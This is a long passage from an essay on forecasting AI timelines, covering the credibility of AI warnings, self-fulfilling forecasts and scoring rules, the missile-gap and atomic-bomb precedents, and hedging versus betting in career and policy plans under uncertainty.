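Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, thinks tech leaders who warn about AI are losing credibility. He calls their warnings "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that advertises how powerful a product is. He argues that earlier warnings about jobs and loss of control did not come true, and that the public is becoming suspicious.

The polls don't show this loss of credibility. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% of Americans in an October 2025 survey thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. The September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll also found widespread concern, and 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies. YouGov found that concern rose sharply among liberals between 2023 and 2026 and barely changed among conservatives. If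 the alarm of 2023 had badly damaged the warners' credibility, concern should have fallen in at least one of those groups.

Media attention has grown too. Hubinger's post, which backed up Coxon's account a day after his resignation, had 37.2 million views by the time Marcus reproduced it. Marcus accepts that people at the companies sincerely believe what they say, but he doubts that their technical expertise gives them much insight into how AI could wipe out humanity. He also blames such warnings for attracting investment to the companies.

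However, people can be concerned about AI without trusting those who warn about it, since much of their concern may come from using AI or reading about accidents. Concern also doesn't guarantee action. In the October 2025 survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots called them at least somewhat helpful, and SmarterArticles describes readers who hear the extinction warning and open a chatbot within the hour. Tornado researchers look at whether people take shelter, but nobody has an equally good measure of how people respond to AI warnings. Support for regulation is probably the closest, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

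People who warn about AI may have kept their audience because few of the dates they predicted have arrived. The first real test will be the forecasts for 2027, and the next will be the end of the decade, which Coxon mentioned. If the predicted events don't happen by then, the damage to credibility may be greatest where trust is already low. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, but only 29% of Republicans did.

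### Sceptics who said "not soon"

Many of the sceptics' forecasts can already be checked, and a good number have failed. Superforecasters, for example, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Once AI succeeded, a listener who had started undecided between them and someone who said 23% should have favoured the second forecast by ten to one. Jones wrote on 8 October 2026 that there was no evidence of AI improving itself. Four weeks later METR published its assessment of Anthropic, in which it guessed that AI accounted for most of the company's recent acceleration.

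People also react when a forecast misses a tornado, and a failed reassurance about AI is a similar error. In the experiment by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, some participants received forecasts that often failed to warn of extreme seasons. They later paid more for protection when there was no warning, which makes sense, but also when there was one. They also gave less weight to the probability in a warning, so they were more likely to overspend when that probability was low. If failed reassurances make people distrust AI sceptics in the same way, the sceptics will find it harder to calm an unfounded panic or stop a government from adopting a wasteful precaution.

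It isn't clear that sceptics have lost credibility in this way. Polls measure how dangerous people think AI is, not whether they still listen to those who called the danger remote. Sceptics also rarely attach a date to "not soon", so their prediction seldom visibly fails on a particular day. A sceptic can move from saying that AI will never do something to saying that the achievement doesn't matter, much as someone warning of a catastrophe can keep postponing its date.

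Scored records of forecasts would make both habits harder, and they needn't take decades to build. Suppose a warner gives each of a series of unrelated events a 20% chance and a sceptic gives each 2%. If the warner's figure is right, the results of about fifteen events will typically favour the warner by a hundred to one, while it will take about thirty to favour the sceptic as strongly if the sceptic's figure is right.

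## When believing a forecast changes the outcome

AI forecasts may affect the outcome they predict, unlike a tornado warning, which can change who takes shelter but not where the tornado goes. People build AI, and what they expect affects how fast they build it. A company that expects its rivals to automate research by 2028 may hurry to do it first, while a government that expects the same thing may order everyone to slow down.

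In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) described a sound bank that fails because depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. He also mentioned two nations that think war is inevitable and arm against each other until it comes. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that is false to begin with and becomes true because people act on it. Merton warned that the prophet will then cite the outcome as proof of having been right from the start.

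Robert Merton used the term "suicidal prophecy" for a forecast that prevents the outcome it predicts. Most people now call such a forecast self-defeating. The 2022 paper *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* gives the example of a candidate whose supporters stay at home because a forecast makes victory look certain. It models this effect as a shift in the probability of victory towards 50%.

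### Forecasts that are true once people believe them

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered him in 1954 by asking whether a forecaster could allow for the public's reaction and publish a figure that would still come true (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023).

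Suppose a forecaster is estimating the chance that AI will take over most bookkeeping by the end of 2028. If accounting firms are sure it won't, the chance is 0.20. The more likely they think it is, the more AI they buy, so publishing a probability of p makes the chance

R(p) = 0.20 + 0.5p.

If she publishes 0.20, the chance becomes 0.30, and if she publishes 0.30, it becomes 0.35. But if she publishes 0.40, it becomes 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.40, and her forecast is exactly right.

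The method also works for a self-defeating forecast. If bookkeepers respond to alarming figures by campaigning for restrictions, the chance might be 0.60 − 0.5p, where p is the published forecast. Publishing 0.60 would then lower the chance to 0.30, but publishing 0.40 would make it 0.40, matching the forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani proved that at least one matching forecast exists whenever the outcome has upper and lower limits and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) objects that to find it, the forecaster has to know exactly how people will react, including how far they will believe her.

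More than one forecast can turn out to be right if people believe it. Suppose AI companies race only if they think their rivals are racing. If they put the chance of a rapid takeoff by 2030 at 0.40 or less, they take their time and the chance is 0.20. If they put it at 0.60 or more, they race and the chance is 0.90. For beliefs between 0.40 and 0.60, the chance rises steadily from 0.20 to 0.90. A trusted forecaster could publish either 0.20 or 0.90 and be right. She would also be right at 0.48, but only if everyone believed exactly that. If people believed 0.50 instead, the chance would be 0.55, and as they revised their beliefs to match, it would climb to 0.90.

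Rewarding forecasters for accuracy can make this worse. The earlier proof that honest reports get the best expected Brier score assumed that a report doesn't affect the event. Here, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for publishing 0.20 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for publishing 0.90. A forecaster who cared only about her score would therefore publish 0.90 and start the race. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) discusses ways to avoid this, such as having the forecaster improve her prediction while treating the outcome as fixed, then repeating the process.

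She might lower her expected penalty by publishing a false forecast. In the first bookkeeping example, the honest forecast of 0.40 has an expected penalty of 0.24. If she publishes zero, the chance stays at 0.20 and her expected penalty is 0.20. A comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that forecasters can gain both by describing the outcome accurately and by making it more predictable.

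None of this gives Nadia a reason to depart from her evidence. Her opinion won't affect what accounting firms buy, so she only has to estimate what they will believe and do. A forecaster with a large audience has to include the effect of her own announcement in her evidence. If only one forecast would be right once published, she can still work out from the evidence which one to publish. If there are two, she can conclude only that either 0.20 or 0.90 will be right if she publishes it. Choosing between them is an action, and she should judge it by its consequences. Unlike Emily, who had to deny that there was a child in front of her, this forecaster can hold a true belief whichever she chooses.

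### The missile gap

In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles ready between mid-1960 and mid-1961. By February 1960, the estimate for mid-1961 had fallen to between 140 and 200 launchers, according to the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). In September 1961, the agencies put the number at 10 to 25. The true figure was four, as the journalist Fred Kaplan said at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*.

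The agencies had good evidence that the missile worked, because they could monitor test flights and had photographed the test site, but they knew almost nothing about how many missiles the Soviet Union was building. By August 1958 they had detected only six test flights, although American engineers thought a missile needed at least twenty before it was ready for use. Kaplan, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, describes a former Air Force officer who could not reconcile so few tests with the forecast of hundreds of missiles. The officer suspected that the CIA was underestimating the number of tests, when the simpler explanation was that the forecast was too high.

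The CIA's chief estimator, Sherman Kent, admitted in a February 1961 note that his staff would have preferred to give no numbers for Soviet missiles. They gave numbers because the missile was such a serious threat. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the figures published until January 1960 described what the Soviet Union could build, but many people read them as what it would probably build. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages".

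The Air Force, which would get money for American missiles, gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles. The Army and Navy expected only about 50 by mid-1961, but few people took them seriously because the two services competed with the Air Force for funds. Although they did have a motive to estimate low, their figure was the closest.

The belief in a missile gap had large effects. Bird and Bird report that after the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or sped up about a dozen nuclear weapons programmes at once and increased funding for science students. John F. Kennedy made the gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. The government also built spy satellites, which finally exposed the error with help from a Soviet colonel who passed secrets to the West. By the spring of 1961, senior officials understood that any gap was in America's favour.

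Policy then changed only partly. Officials began to worry less about a surprise attack and more about Soviet-backed insurgencies, but they still built about 1,000 land-based missiles. Kennedy asked his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, why the country had to buy so many. The historian Timothy Naftali told an audience at the JFK Library that the reason was political, because nobody wanted to risk falling behind if the Soviet Union later began a large programme. In his 1967 *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, McNamara listed 1,000 land-based launchers and 656 on submarines, and still argued for planning on the "worst plausible case".

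That build-up may have pushed the Soviet Union to match it, helping to create the threat that Americans had wrongly believed in. Kaplan raised this possibility but added that others think the Soviet Union would have built the missiles anyway. Khrushchev's bluff is a clearer case of a belief backfiring. Because he was weak, he wanted Americans to think he was strong, and they responded by widening their lead. Naftali thinks that Khrushchev became more aggressive after an American official corrected the error by publicly announcing that the United States was ahead, and that this led to the Cuban Missile Crisis.

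### The German atomic bomb

The belief that Germany was close to an atomic bomb rested on better evidence. Scientists there had first split uranium in 1938. HistoryNet adds that German physicists were known to have begun uranium research two years before the Americans, and that the Germans quickly rebuilt a damaged plant in Norway that made heavy water, which is used in one kind of reactor. Germany also had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists.

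Yet by the end of 1942, according to the Nuclear Museum, the Germans had decided that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. The Allies didn't know this, and uncertainty and fear of the worst case drove them to spy on German research, sabotage it and, above all, try to build a bomb first (Preston, 2017). In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was far behind. According to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, who led the team's scientific work, later called the evidence "irrefutable" and noted that it came eight months before the first American test.

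The discovery didn't stop the American project. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August. The original fear could have justified starting the work, because a Nazi government with the only atomic bomb would have been so dangerous that even a fairly low credence in that outcome was enough to act on. But that argument no longer applied by the end of 1944, and the project continued because it was nearly finished and the country was still at war with Japan.

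The fear that somebody would soon have an atomic bomb came true partly because the people who feared this built one. Their fear about Germany was a false alarm, but American experts soon made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. It tested a bomb in 1949, although Houghton describes a consensus that it would not have one before 1953.

### Whether short timelines speed up the race

Some people think warnings about AI are having the same effect as the fear of a German bomb did. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, argues that people who announced that AGI was imminent wanted to slow AI down but accelerated it. In his view, they gave AI companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that the technology was vital to the nation's survival. He suggests that this partly explains why Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reacted so aggressively when Anthropic resisted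 the use of its AI for mass surveillance and for drones that act without human control.

In her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor made the related argument that people who say powerful AI is near attract more money than people who say it is far away, so the public will hear too many short timelines whatever the evidence supports. She compared this to the missile gap, which she called a lie by the Air Force. McNamara also thought the Air Force was wrong, but in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he says that it misread very limited data and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. His account suggests that an incentive can distort the estimates of sincere people, which if anything makes Taylor's warning more useful.

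Marcus describes the effects of a forecast, which have no bearing on whether it is true, while Taylor describes how forecasts get made, which does affect how much to trust them. If a company's head would announce a short timeline whether or not he believed it, his announcement is not evidence for or against AI coming soon. The Army and Navy also had a motive for their low missile estimates, and the people who dismissed those estimates for that reason ended up with a less accurate one. Taylor's theory also fits only part of AI's recent record. In Todd's review, company leaders did expect progress slightly too soon, but most other forecasters, including many with nothing to sell, expected it too late.

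One reply to Marcus is that companies would race for the money anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic now bring in so much revenue that they don't need predictions of very powerful AI to attract investors. This reply is strong for 2026 but weaker for earlier years, because people who expected very powerful AI founded OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, well before either had much to sell. Belief may have mattered most at the start, and new warnings may now have little effect. Marcus concedes that both America and China will have large language models "no matter what".

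Another reply is that the belief may be true. Marcus wrote in the summer of 2025 that timelines of two to three years didn't "pass the sniff test", and he saw no evidence that AI could outcompete scientists at anything but menial work. Williams notes that since then, a mathematician at Anthropic has used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and METR has found that the company's progress has roughly doubled in speed. If the warnings are accurate, they aren't self-fulfilling in Merton's sense, which requires a belief that starts out false.

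That doesn't fully answer Marcus, since a true warning can speed up a race as easily as a false one. But it changes who learns from the warning. Anthropic's staff knew how fast their research was going before METR published anything, so silence would have kept the news from voters and officials, who might want to slow the race, more than from the people running it. Foreign governments and investors are a harder case, because they may learn from the same publication and respond by racing.

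### When a warning slows things down

Belief in short timelines has also led people to ask for a slowdown. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause, but in November he outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

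Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 only assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and in the same post they call for one. Ideally, they say, the whole industry would pause first, and an international agreement would follow. They argue that companies aren't on track to make such a system safe, and that China could probably steal the method for training it. After reading the post, someone who fears an unsafe system has a reason to support a pause, while someone who mainly fears China may want to move faster.

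If governments slow AI down and 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, many people will say the forecast of one was wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives that milestone a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, while a sceptic gives it 5% in either case. A listener thinks each is equally likely to be right, and the milestone doesn't arrive. If there was no slowdown, the listener's credence in the forecaster's method should fall from 50% to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.95), or about 30%. If there was one, it should fall only to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.95), or about 49%, so the listener would learn almost nothing about who had been right.

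Forecasters could abuse an exception for "substantial" slowdowns by counting almost any new rule as one afterwards, so that the forecast could never fail. They should say beforehand what would count and how much delay it would cause. Even a wait of the length Amodei proposes could push a milestone from late 2027 into 2028, which would make a forecast for 2027 wrong but would make very little difference to anyone's safety.

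It should also be possible to trace how the warning prevented the event. The missile-gap estimates were simply false, so America didn't avoid the danger by heeding them. American missiles could explain why the Soviet Union didn't gain a lead, but not why it had only four missiles. The CIA later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to deploy only a small force of their first model while they developed a better one. For AI, the equivalent evidence would be a record of which training runs companies delayed and what those runs would probably have produced.

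### Deciding what to publish

Ruth thinks there is a 0.2 chance of a rapid takeoff by the end of 2028, and she is deciding whether to publish her forecast. Suppose a takeoff would do 100 units of harm if the government were unprepared and 80 if it had prepared. If she stays silent and the government does nothing, the expected harm is 0.2 × 100 = 20. If publishing leads the government to prepare but also encourages a race that raises the chance to 0.22, the expected harm is 0.22 × 80 = 17.6, so she should publish. The expected harm is the same either way if the race raises the chance to 0.25, so she should stay silent if she expects it to add more than five percentage points. If publishing led to a slowdown instead of a race, the case for publishing would be stronger.

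A single report will have much smaller effects than these, but that is true of its effect on preparation as well as its effect on the race, so Ruth still has to compare the two. She should ask who will read the forecast, what they could do about it, and whether the companies already know what she knows. People who publish long timelines have to ask similar questions, since a reassuring forecast may slow a race but may also delay work on safety.

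Whatever Ruth decides, she shouldn't change the number to discourage a race or frighten people into a slowdown, because readers such as Nadia and Marta will use it for their own decisions. It would be better to brief officials privately, leave out technical details that would help a company move faster, or publish separate probabilities for a world with a slowdown and a world without one.

Silence can also let an error grow. Photographs from spy flights gave President Eisenhower good reason to doubt the missile gap, but he couldn't cite them without revealing the flights. His critics relied on leaked Air Force estimates, which went largely unanswered in public.

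If Ruth does publish, she should account for how her announcement will affect the chance. If she expects it to raise the chance from 0.20 to 0.22, the honest figure to print is 0.22, because that will be the chance once people have read the announcement.

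## Hedging across forecasts or betting on one

Someone who agrees with Ruth's forecast still has to decide what to do about a 20% chance. They can hedge, by choosing a plan that turns out tolerably well whether AI comes early or late, or bet, by picking one timeline and making the plan that suits it best. People argued about which to do in the summer of 2025, after the computational physicist ended a critique of the model behind *AI 2027* with some advice.

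The physicist didn't mind people building rough models or writing stories about the future, but objected to "basing life decisions" on them, and had seen people do that with *AI 2027*. The physicist offered no alternative model, because it would probably have been shaky too, and instead advised people to look for plans "robust to extreme uncertainty" about AI and avoid actions that "could blow up in your face" if they rested on a bad mistake.

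In a reply on LessWrong, an AI governance researcher welcomed the technical criticism but rejected the advice. The researcher argued that doing nothing is also a bet, because people who ignore a bad model still act on some view of the future, such as the rule that staying in one's job is usually right. That rule may help someone who is bored and tempted to resign, but it is less useful during a technological upheaval. The researcher also thought that far more people were underreacting to AI than overreacting, so warning the few who had changed their plans targeted the wrong group.

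A quick search for such people had found some who moved into AI safety careers, saved more, donated instead of saving, or put off having children, starting a PhD or buying a house. The researcher called these reasonable hedges and thought none would do irreversible damage if AI came late. That seems right for most of the list, but not for a 41-year-old who puts off having a child. The point about underreaction is also a poor guide for any one person. If Ruth has already left a secure job because of her forecast, the fact that millions of others ignore AI is no reason for her to give up her pension as well.

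The reply is stronger on AI governance, where the researcher doubted that good robust plans exist. Someone who expects transformative AI within a few years might go into state politics or work with the current administration straight away. Someone who expects it in thirty years might do better to build up expertise in industry or a federal agency. A career halfway between these could be poor preparation for either future. The researcher conceded that in governance a false alarm might do more harm than a miss, but said this depends on the actual consequences of each.

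Readers of the critique asked what people should use instead of a bad model. One suggested a wide range of models, including some in which progress slows or stops, with very little weight on *AI 2027*. Another thought that having no formal model could be better than having a bad one, citing the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that the Soviet economy would overtake America's and an influential paper on public debt whose findings were much weaker after someone corrected a spreadsheet error. But a person who relies on intuition also has a view of the future, and leaving it unwritten doesn't make it more accurate.

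In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the AI 2027 model should have allowed for more uncertainty. But he thinks the physicist who wrote the critique was holding it to the standards of physics, which no forecast involving human behaviour can meet. People have to make decisions without such a forecast, so he thinks they should use rough probabilities, along with the reasons behind them.

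Readers should adjust their probabilities only a little in response to a poorly supported forecast. But they still need some probabilities to judge which plans are robust, because almost any plan will fail in some imaginable future and nobody can prepare for all of them.

### "No regret" policies

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, faced the same problem in choosing which policies to recommend. In *Import AI 405*, a 2025 issue of his newsletter, he wrote that he had so far supported only "no regret" actions, which would help whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. He wanted independent organizations to measure and test AI systems, and governments to monitor AI's effects on the economy. He also wanted more investment in chip factories and power stations, and better security at the leading AI companies.

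But Clark was increasingly worried that powerful AI might arrive in late 2026 or 2027, and in that case he thought these measures would almost certainly not be enough. He listed three stronger ones that people would probably regret if AI came later:

- Extreme security at AI companies would make spies and hackers less of a threat, but it would also make life unpleasant for staff and slow down progress. Companies might later abandon it.
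- Compulsory testing by outsiders before a model's release would add friction and could cause a political backlash. Clark saw a preview of this in the 2024 fight over SB 1047, a Californian AI bill.
- Loud warnings about particular misuses could win politicians' attention, but if the misuses didn't happen, people would take later warnings less seriously. The warnings might also give someone the idea.

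One critic found this list outrageous. Anthropic's chief executive was talking about a 10% to 25% chance that everyone would die, the critic wrote, while its head of policy worried that testing might be annoying. Another reader answered that Clark was leaning toward the stronger measures, because he was asking whether he should take them more seriously. Clark's text supports that reading, but the critic was right that the harms are very unequal. By the threshold rule, even a small reduction in a 10% chance of extinction would justify a great deal of friction.

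The phrase "no regret" is also misleading. Clark uses it for actions that are better than doing nothing on any timeline, but in decision theory an action has no regret only if it turns out to be the best one available. Clark's mild measures fail that test if AI comes in 2027, since by his own account the world would then have needed much more. Some may not even be better than doing nothing in that case. If the danger is that AI will advance too fast to control, new chip factories could make it worse.

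### Keeping the largest regret small

Suppose Nadia's daughter, Elena, wants to work on AI policy. She could join a legislator's staff now, which would prepare her best if AI comes early. She could spend years on a doctorate, which would make her more influential if AI comes late. Or she could hedge by taking a junior government job and studying part-time. The table shows how much good each plan would do, on a scale from 0 to 10.

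| | AI comes early | AI comes late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on early AI: join the legislator | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Bet on late AI: take the doctorate | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Hedge: work and study part-time | 6 | 7 | 4 |

If AI comes early, the hedge does 4 points less good than the best plan, and if AI comes late, 3 points less. Its largest regret is therefore 4, compared with 7 and 8 for the two bets. Under the minimax regret rule, Elena chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which is the hedge. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) traces the rule to the statisticians Abraham Wald and Leonard Savage in the early 1950s. The rule is attractive because Elena can use it without knowing how likely AI is to come early.

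If she does have a credence, p, that AI will come early, she can compare expected values:

- joining the legislator: 10p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 7p
- taking the doctorate: 2p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 8p
- hedging: 6p + 7(1 − p) = 7 − p

The hedge beats the doctorate when p is above 3/7, or about 0.43, and beats joining the legislator when p is below 0.50, so it has the highest expected value only between those two points. Even there, it beats the better of the two bets by at most about 0.27 points. At Ruth's credence of 0.2, the doctorate is worth 8.4 and the hedge 6.8. At 0.8, joining the legislator is worth 8.6 and the hedge 6.2.

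Someone with good evidence therefore gives up a lot by following the minimax regret rule, which makes more sense when the evidence is too vague to support a single probability. If Elena can say only that p is between 0.3 and 0.6, each of the three plans is best for part of that range. On one view of imprecise credences, she may then choose any of them, with no special preference for carrying on as before. She could reasonably use the size of the regrets to decide. But if her range is 0.05 to 0.35, the doctorate is best throughout, and she has no need to hedge.

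Oddly, adding an option that the rule doesn't recommend can also change which of the other options it does recommend. Suppose Elena could leave university now to join an emergency planning group, which would do 14 points of good if AI came early and none if it came late. This raises the best possible result for early AI from 10 to 14, so the largest regret of the hedge rises from 4 to 8, while that of joining the legislator stays at 7. The new option has a largest regret of 10, so the rule doesn't recommend it, but the rule now ranks joining the legislator above hedging. Adding an option never changes the ranking of the others by expected value.

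Whether to hedge also depends on how good the available hedge is. Suppose the part-time course is so thin and the junior job so dull that together they do only 2 points of good whenever AI comes. The hedge's largest regret is then 8, so joining the legislator, with a largest regret of 7, is better even by the minimax regret rule. Joining the legislator also does more good than the hedge in both futures, so Elena shouldn't hedge whatever her credence. The governance researcher feared that compromise plans in that field were like this. Much of the argument with the physicist is therefore about the numbers in the bottom row of the table. These will differ from one decision to another, since a career may have nothing like the cheap break clause that an office lease can have.

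### Plans that can change

Analysts at the research organization RAND use a method called robust decision making for problems such as water supply and coastal flooding. These problems often involve what RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) calls deep uncertainty, in which the people concerned don't know, or can't agree on, how actions, consequences and probabilities are related. The analysts start with a plan rather than a forecast, use computers to test it against many possible futures, and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then revise the plan to deal with those conditions and compare the tradeoffs of each version.

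Marta, the minister planning her country's colleges, could use this method. Her officials might vary the date at which AI takes over office work, the speed of job losses and the effect on tax revenue, and test her plan against a thousand combinations. Suppose it fails mainly when job losses before 2030 and a fall in revenue occur together. She could then prepare a retraining fund to open if the share of graduates who find work within six months drops below a set level. The officials could find this weakness without first agreeing on how likely those conditions are, but Marta would still need a rough probability to decide how much money to set aside.

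A plan that can change is often better than a fixed compromise. Suppose Elena joins the legislator now and starts a doctorate in 2030 if AI hasn't transformed the world by then. If AI comes late, she does 6 points of good, which is less than if she hadn't lost those years but twice what she would do by staying with the legislator. If AI comes early, she still does 10. The plan's expected value is 6 + 4p, which is higher than the doctorate's if p is above a third. Its largest regret is 4, the same as the original hedge's.

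Elena would gain less from starting the doctorate first and switching if AI speeds up, because she might then have only a few months to find a job and learn how a legislature works. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, counts this as a reason to plan for short timelines first, since people who turn out to have more time can use it to change plans. But Delaney also notes that some long projects, such as building a community, take many years and nobody can rush them at the end. If Elena's doctorate were like that, she could lose most of its value by waiting until 2030.

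Changing plans also works only if the early work does no harm. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects work aimed at short timelines to remain fairly useful if AI comes late, and thinks work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes early. One reader doubted this, because AI companies have used the nearness of powerful AI to justify pushing the technology forward. Joining the legislator could do more harm than good in the late future if it meant helping to start a race.

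### A group can hedge while its members specialize

In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of dates, and many of them have broad ranges themselves. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that it will take between 3 and 100 years. He reads one of Kokotajlo's forecasts as giving a 28% chance of AI that matches top experts during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still. Someone who planned only for the next term, because it is the most likely, would ignore nearly two-thirds of the probability.

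Ord warns against using this uncertainty as an excuse. If a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor of the town below can't carry on as if it won't, just because experts also find a quiet year credible. The mayor also can't wait until the experts are sure. Ord expects the uncertainty about AI to last until the events happen, when only crude and hasty responses will be possible.

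He thinks governments, universities and civil society should do much more to prepare for early AI. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be betting on early AI, not just hedging against it, though he admits that nobody knows exactly what they are all working on. As a result, they may neglect projects that take five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book.

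Ord gives the example of his own book, *The Precipice*, on threats to humanity's survival. He nearly didn't write it because he feared that AI might come too soon, but it drew many people into the field. He estimates that a new book would take about five years to have a real effect, and that transformative AI has about a one-in-five chance of arriving before then. That chance would reduce the book's expected value to 80% of what it would otherwise be. If he could spend the same time on work that had an immediate effect, the book would still be the better choice as long as it would do more than 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as much good when it took effect before transformative AI arrived.

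Forecast AI timelines have shortened since March. For someone who thinks the chance of being too late is 60%, the book must do 2.5 times as much good as the alternative. That doesn't rule the book out, since Ord says a person's best option is often several times better than the next best. But he accepts that work on AI safety may be worth more now than later because so few people are doing it, and that this can outweigh the risk of finishing too late.

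A group can hedge even if each member bets on a single forecast. Suppose Elena has many classmates who face the same choice, and that the part-time option is the bad one, worth 2 points. If half of them join legislators and half take doctorates, the average student does (10 + 2)/2 = 6 points of good if AI comes early and (3 + 10)/2 = 6.5 if it comes late. That is almost as good as the original hedge of 6 and 7. If 8 in every 15 students bet on early AI, the average is about 6.3 in either future and the group's largest regret is about 3.7.

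The economist Charles Manski has studied this kind of division for planners who must choose between two medical or social treatments without knowing which is better. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that giving everyone the same treatment avoids one kind of error but risks a large error of the other kind. Dividing people between the treatments produces both kinds of error but limits their size. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) points out that laws or norms of equal treatment may prevent a planner from doing this. The same would be true of many AI policies. Marta could fund both short and long research projects, but she could hardly require half of the country's AI companies to undergo testing and exempt the rest.

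Besides minimizing regret, diminishing returns are a reason to spread people across plans. If Elena's classmates all have a credence of 0.2 in early AI, and each extra person on a plan does as much good as the last, the expected value is highest when everyone takes a doctorate. But extra people usually add less as a field fills up. Suppose 100 people are choosing, and each doubling of the number who prepare for early AI, or for late AI, adds the same amount of good in that future. Then the best division matches the probabilities, with 20 people preparing for early AI and 80 for late AI.

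With that division, one more person would do about as much good in either group, so people can choose a group based on their strengths. Delaney thinks people who work at leading AI companies or in key government jobs should concentrate on very short timelines, while high-school students should concentrate on longer ones, even if they all agree on the probabilities. So a student can prepare for 2040 without believing that AI will come late. But the 100 people are hedged as a whole only if they know roughly what the others are doing. If they all read the same forecast and each separately prepares for the most likely future, they will all make the same bet.

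### Where the work makes most difference

The division into 20 and 80 assumed that a person's work would be equally valuable in either future. Leverage is how much difference a person's work makes if a given timeline turns out to be true, and a less probable timeline may deserve the most attention if work on it has more leverage. If work on early AI has three times the leverage of work on late AI, the weights change from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.6 and 0.8. The best division is then 43 people for early AI and 57 for late AI, although everyone's credence in early AI is still 0.2.

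People who think safety work has more leverage if timelines are short usually start by arguing that if AI comes soon, few people will have had time to work on making it safe, so each of them matters more. If it comes in twenty years, governments and many other organizations will probably have joined in. It is also easier to prepare for 2028 than for 2045, because today's companies, technology and politicians are likely to still matter in 2028. Ord points out that by 2035 different companies could be in the lead, China could have overtaken the United States in chips, and public opinion about AI could have changed completely.

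On longer timelines, however, the field of AI risk will have had more time to grow. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and William MacAskill note that the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much of this work, has grown by about 10% to 25% a year. If that continued for eight years, its resources would grow two- to sixfold. Its members would also understand the problem better, and today's students would have become senior officials. Delaney adds that the current American administration may be unusually unwilling to regulate AI, which is another reason to plan for its successors.

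Delaney gives two seemingly conflicting arguments about how the risk of catastrophe should affect which timelines people work on. People who think catastrophe is unlikely should expect most of the danger to lie in unusually short timelines, so they should work on those. People who think it is very likely should expect humanity to survive mainly if AI comes late, so they should work on long timelines.

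A common model of success reconciles them. It assumes that a fixed amount of work changes the chance of catastrophe, r, by an amount proportional to r(1 − r), so work makes the most difference when the outcome is most uncertain and very little when it is nearly certain. Suppose an optimist puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% if AI comes early and 5% if it comes late. Work on early AI then has a leverage of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, about five times the 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for late AI. For a pessimist who puts the chances at 95% and 50%, work on late AI has about five times more leverage. The optimist and the pessimist can therefore disagree about which timeline to work on even if they have the same forecast of when AI will arrive.

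Taylor and MacAskill think most discussions also leave out how good the future would be if humanity kept control of AI. Preventing an AI takeover achieves less if a dictator takes over instead. They compare scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2035 scenario, institutions would have had longer to prepare, and progress would probably be slower once AI was doing the research. In the 2045 scenario, however, China would be more likely to lead, which they think would make concentrated power more likely.

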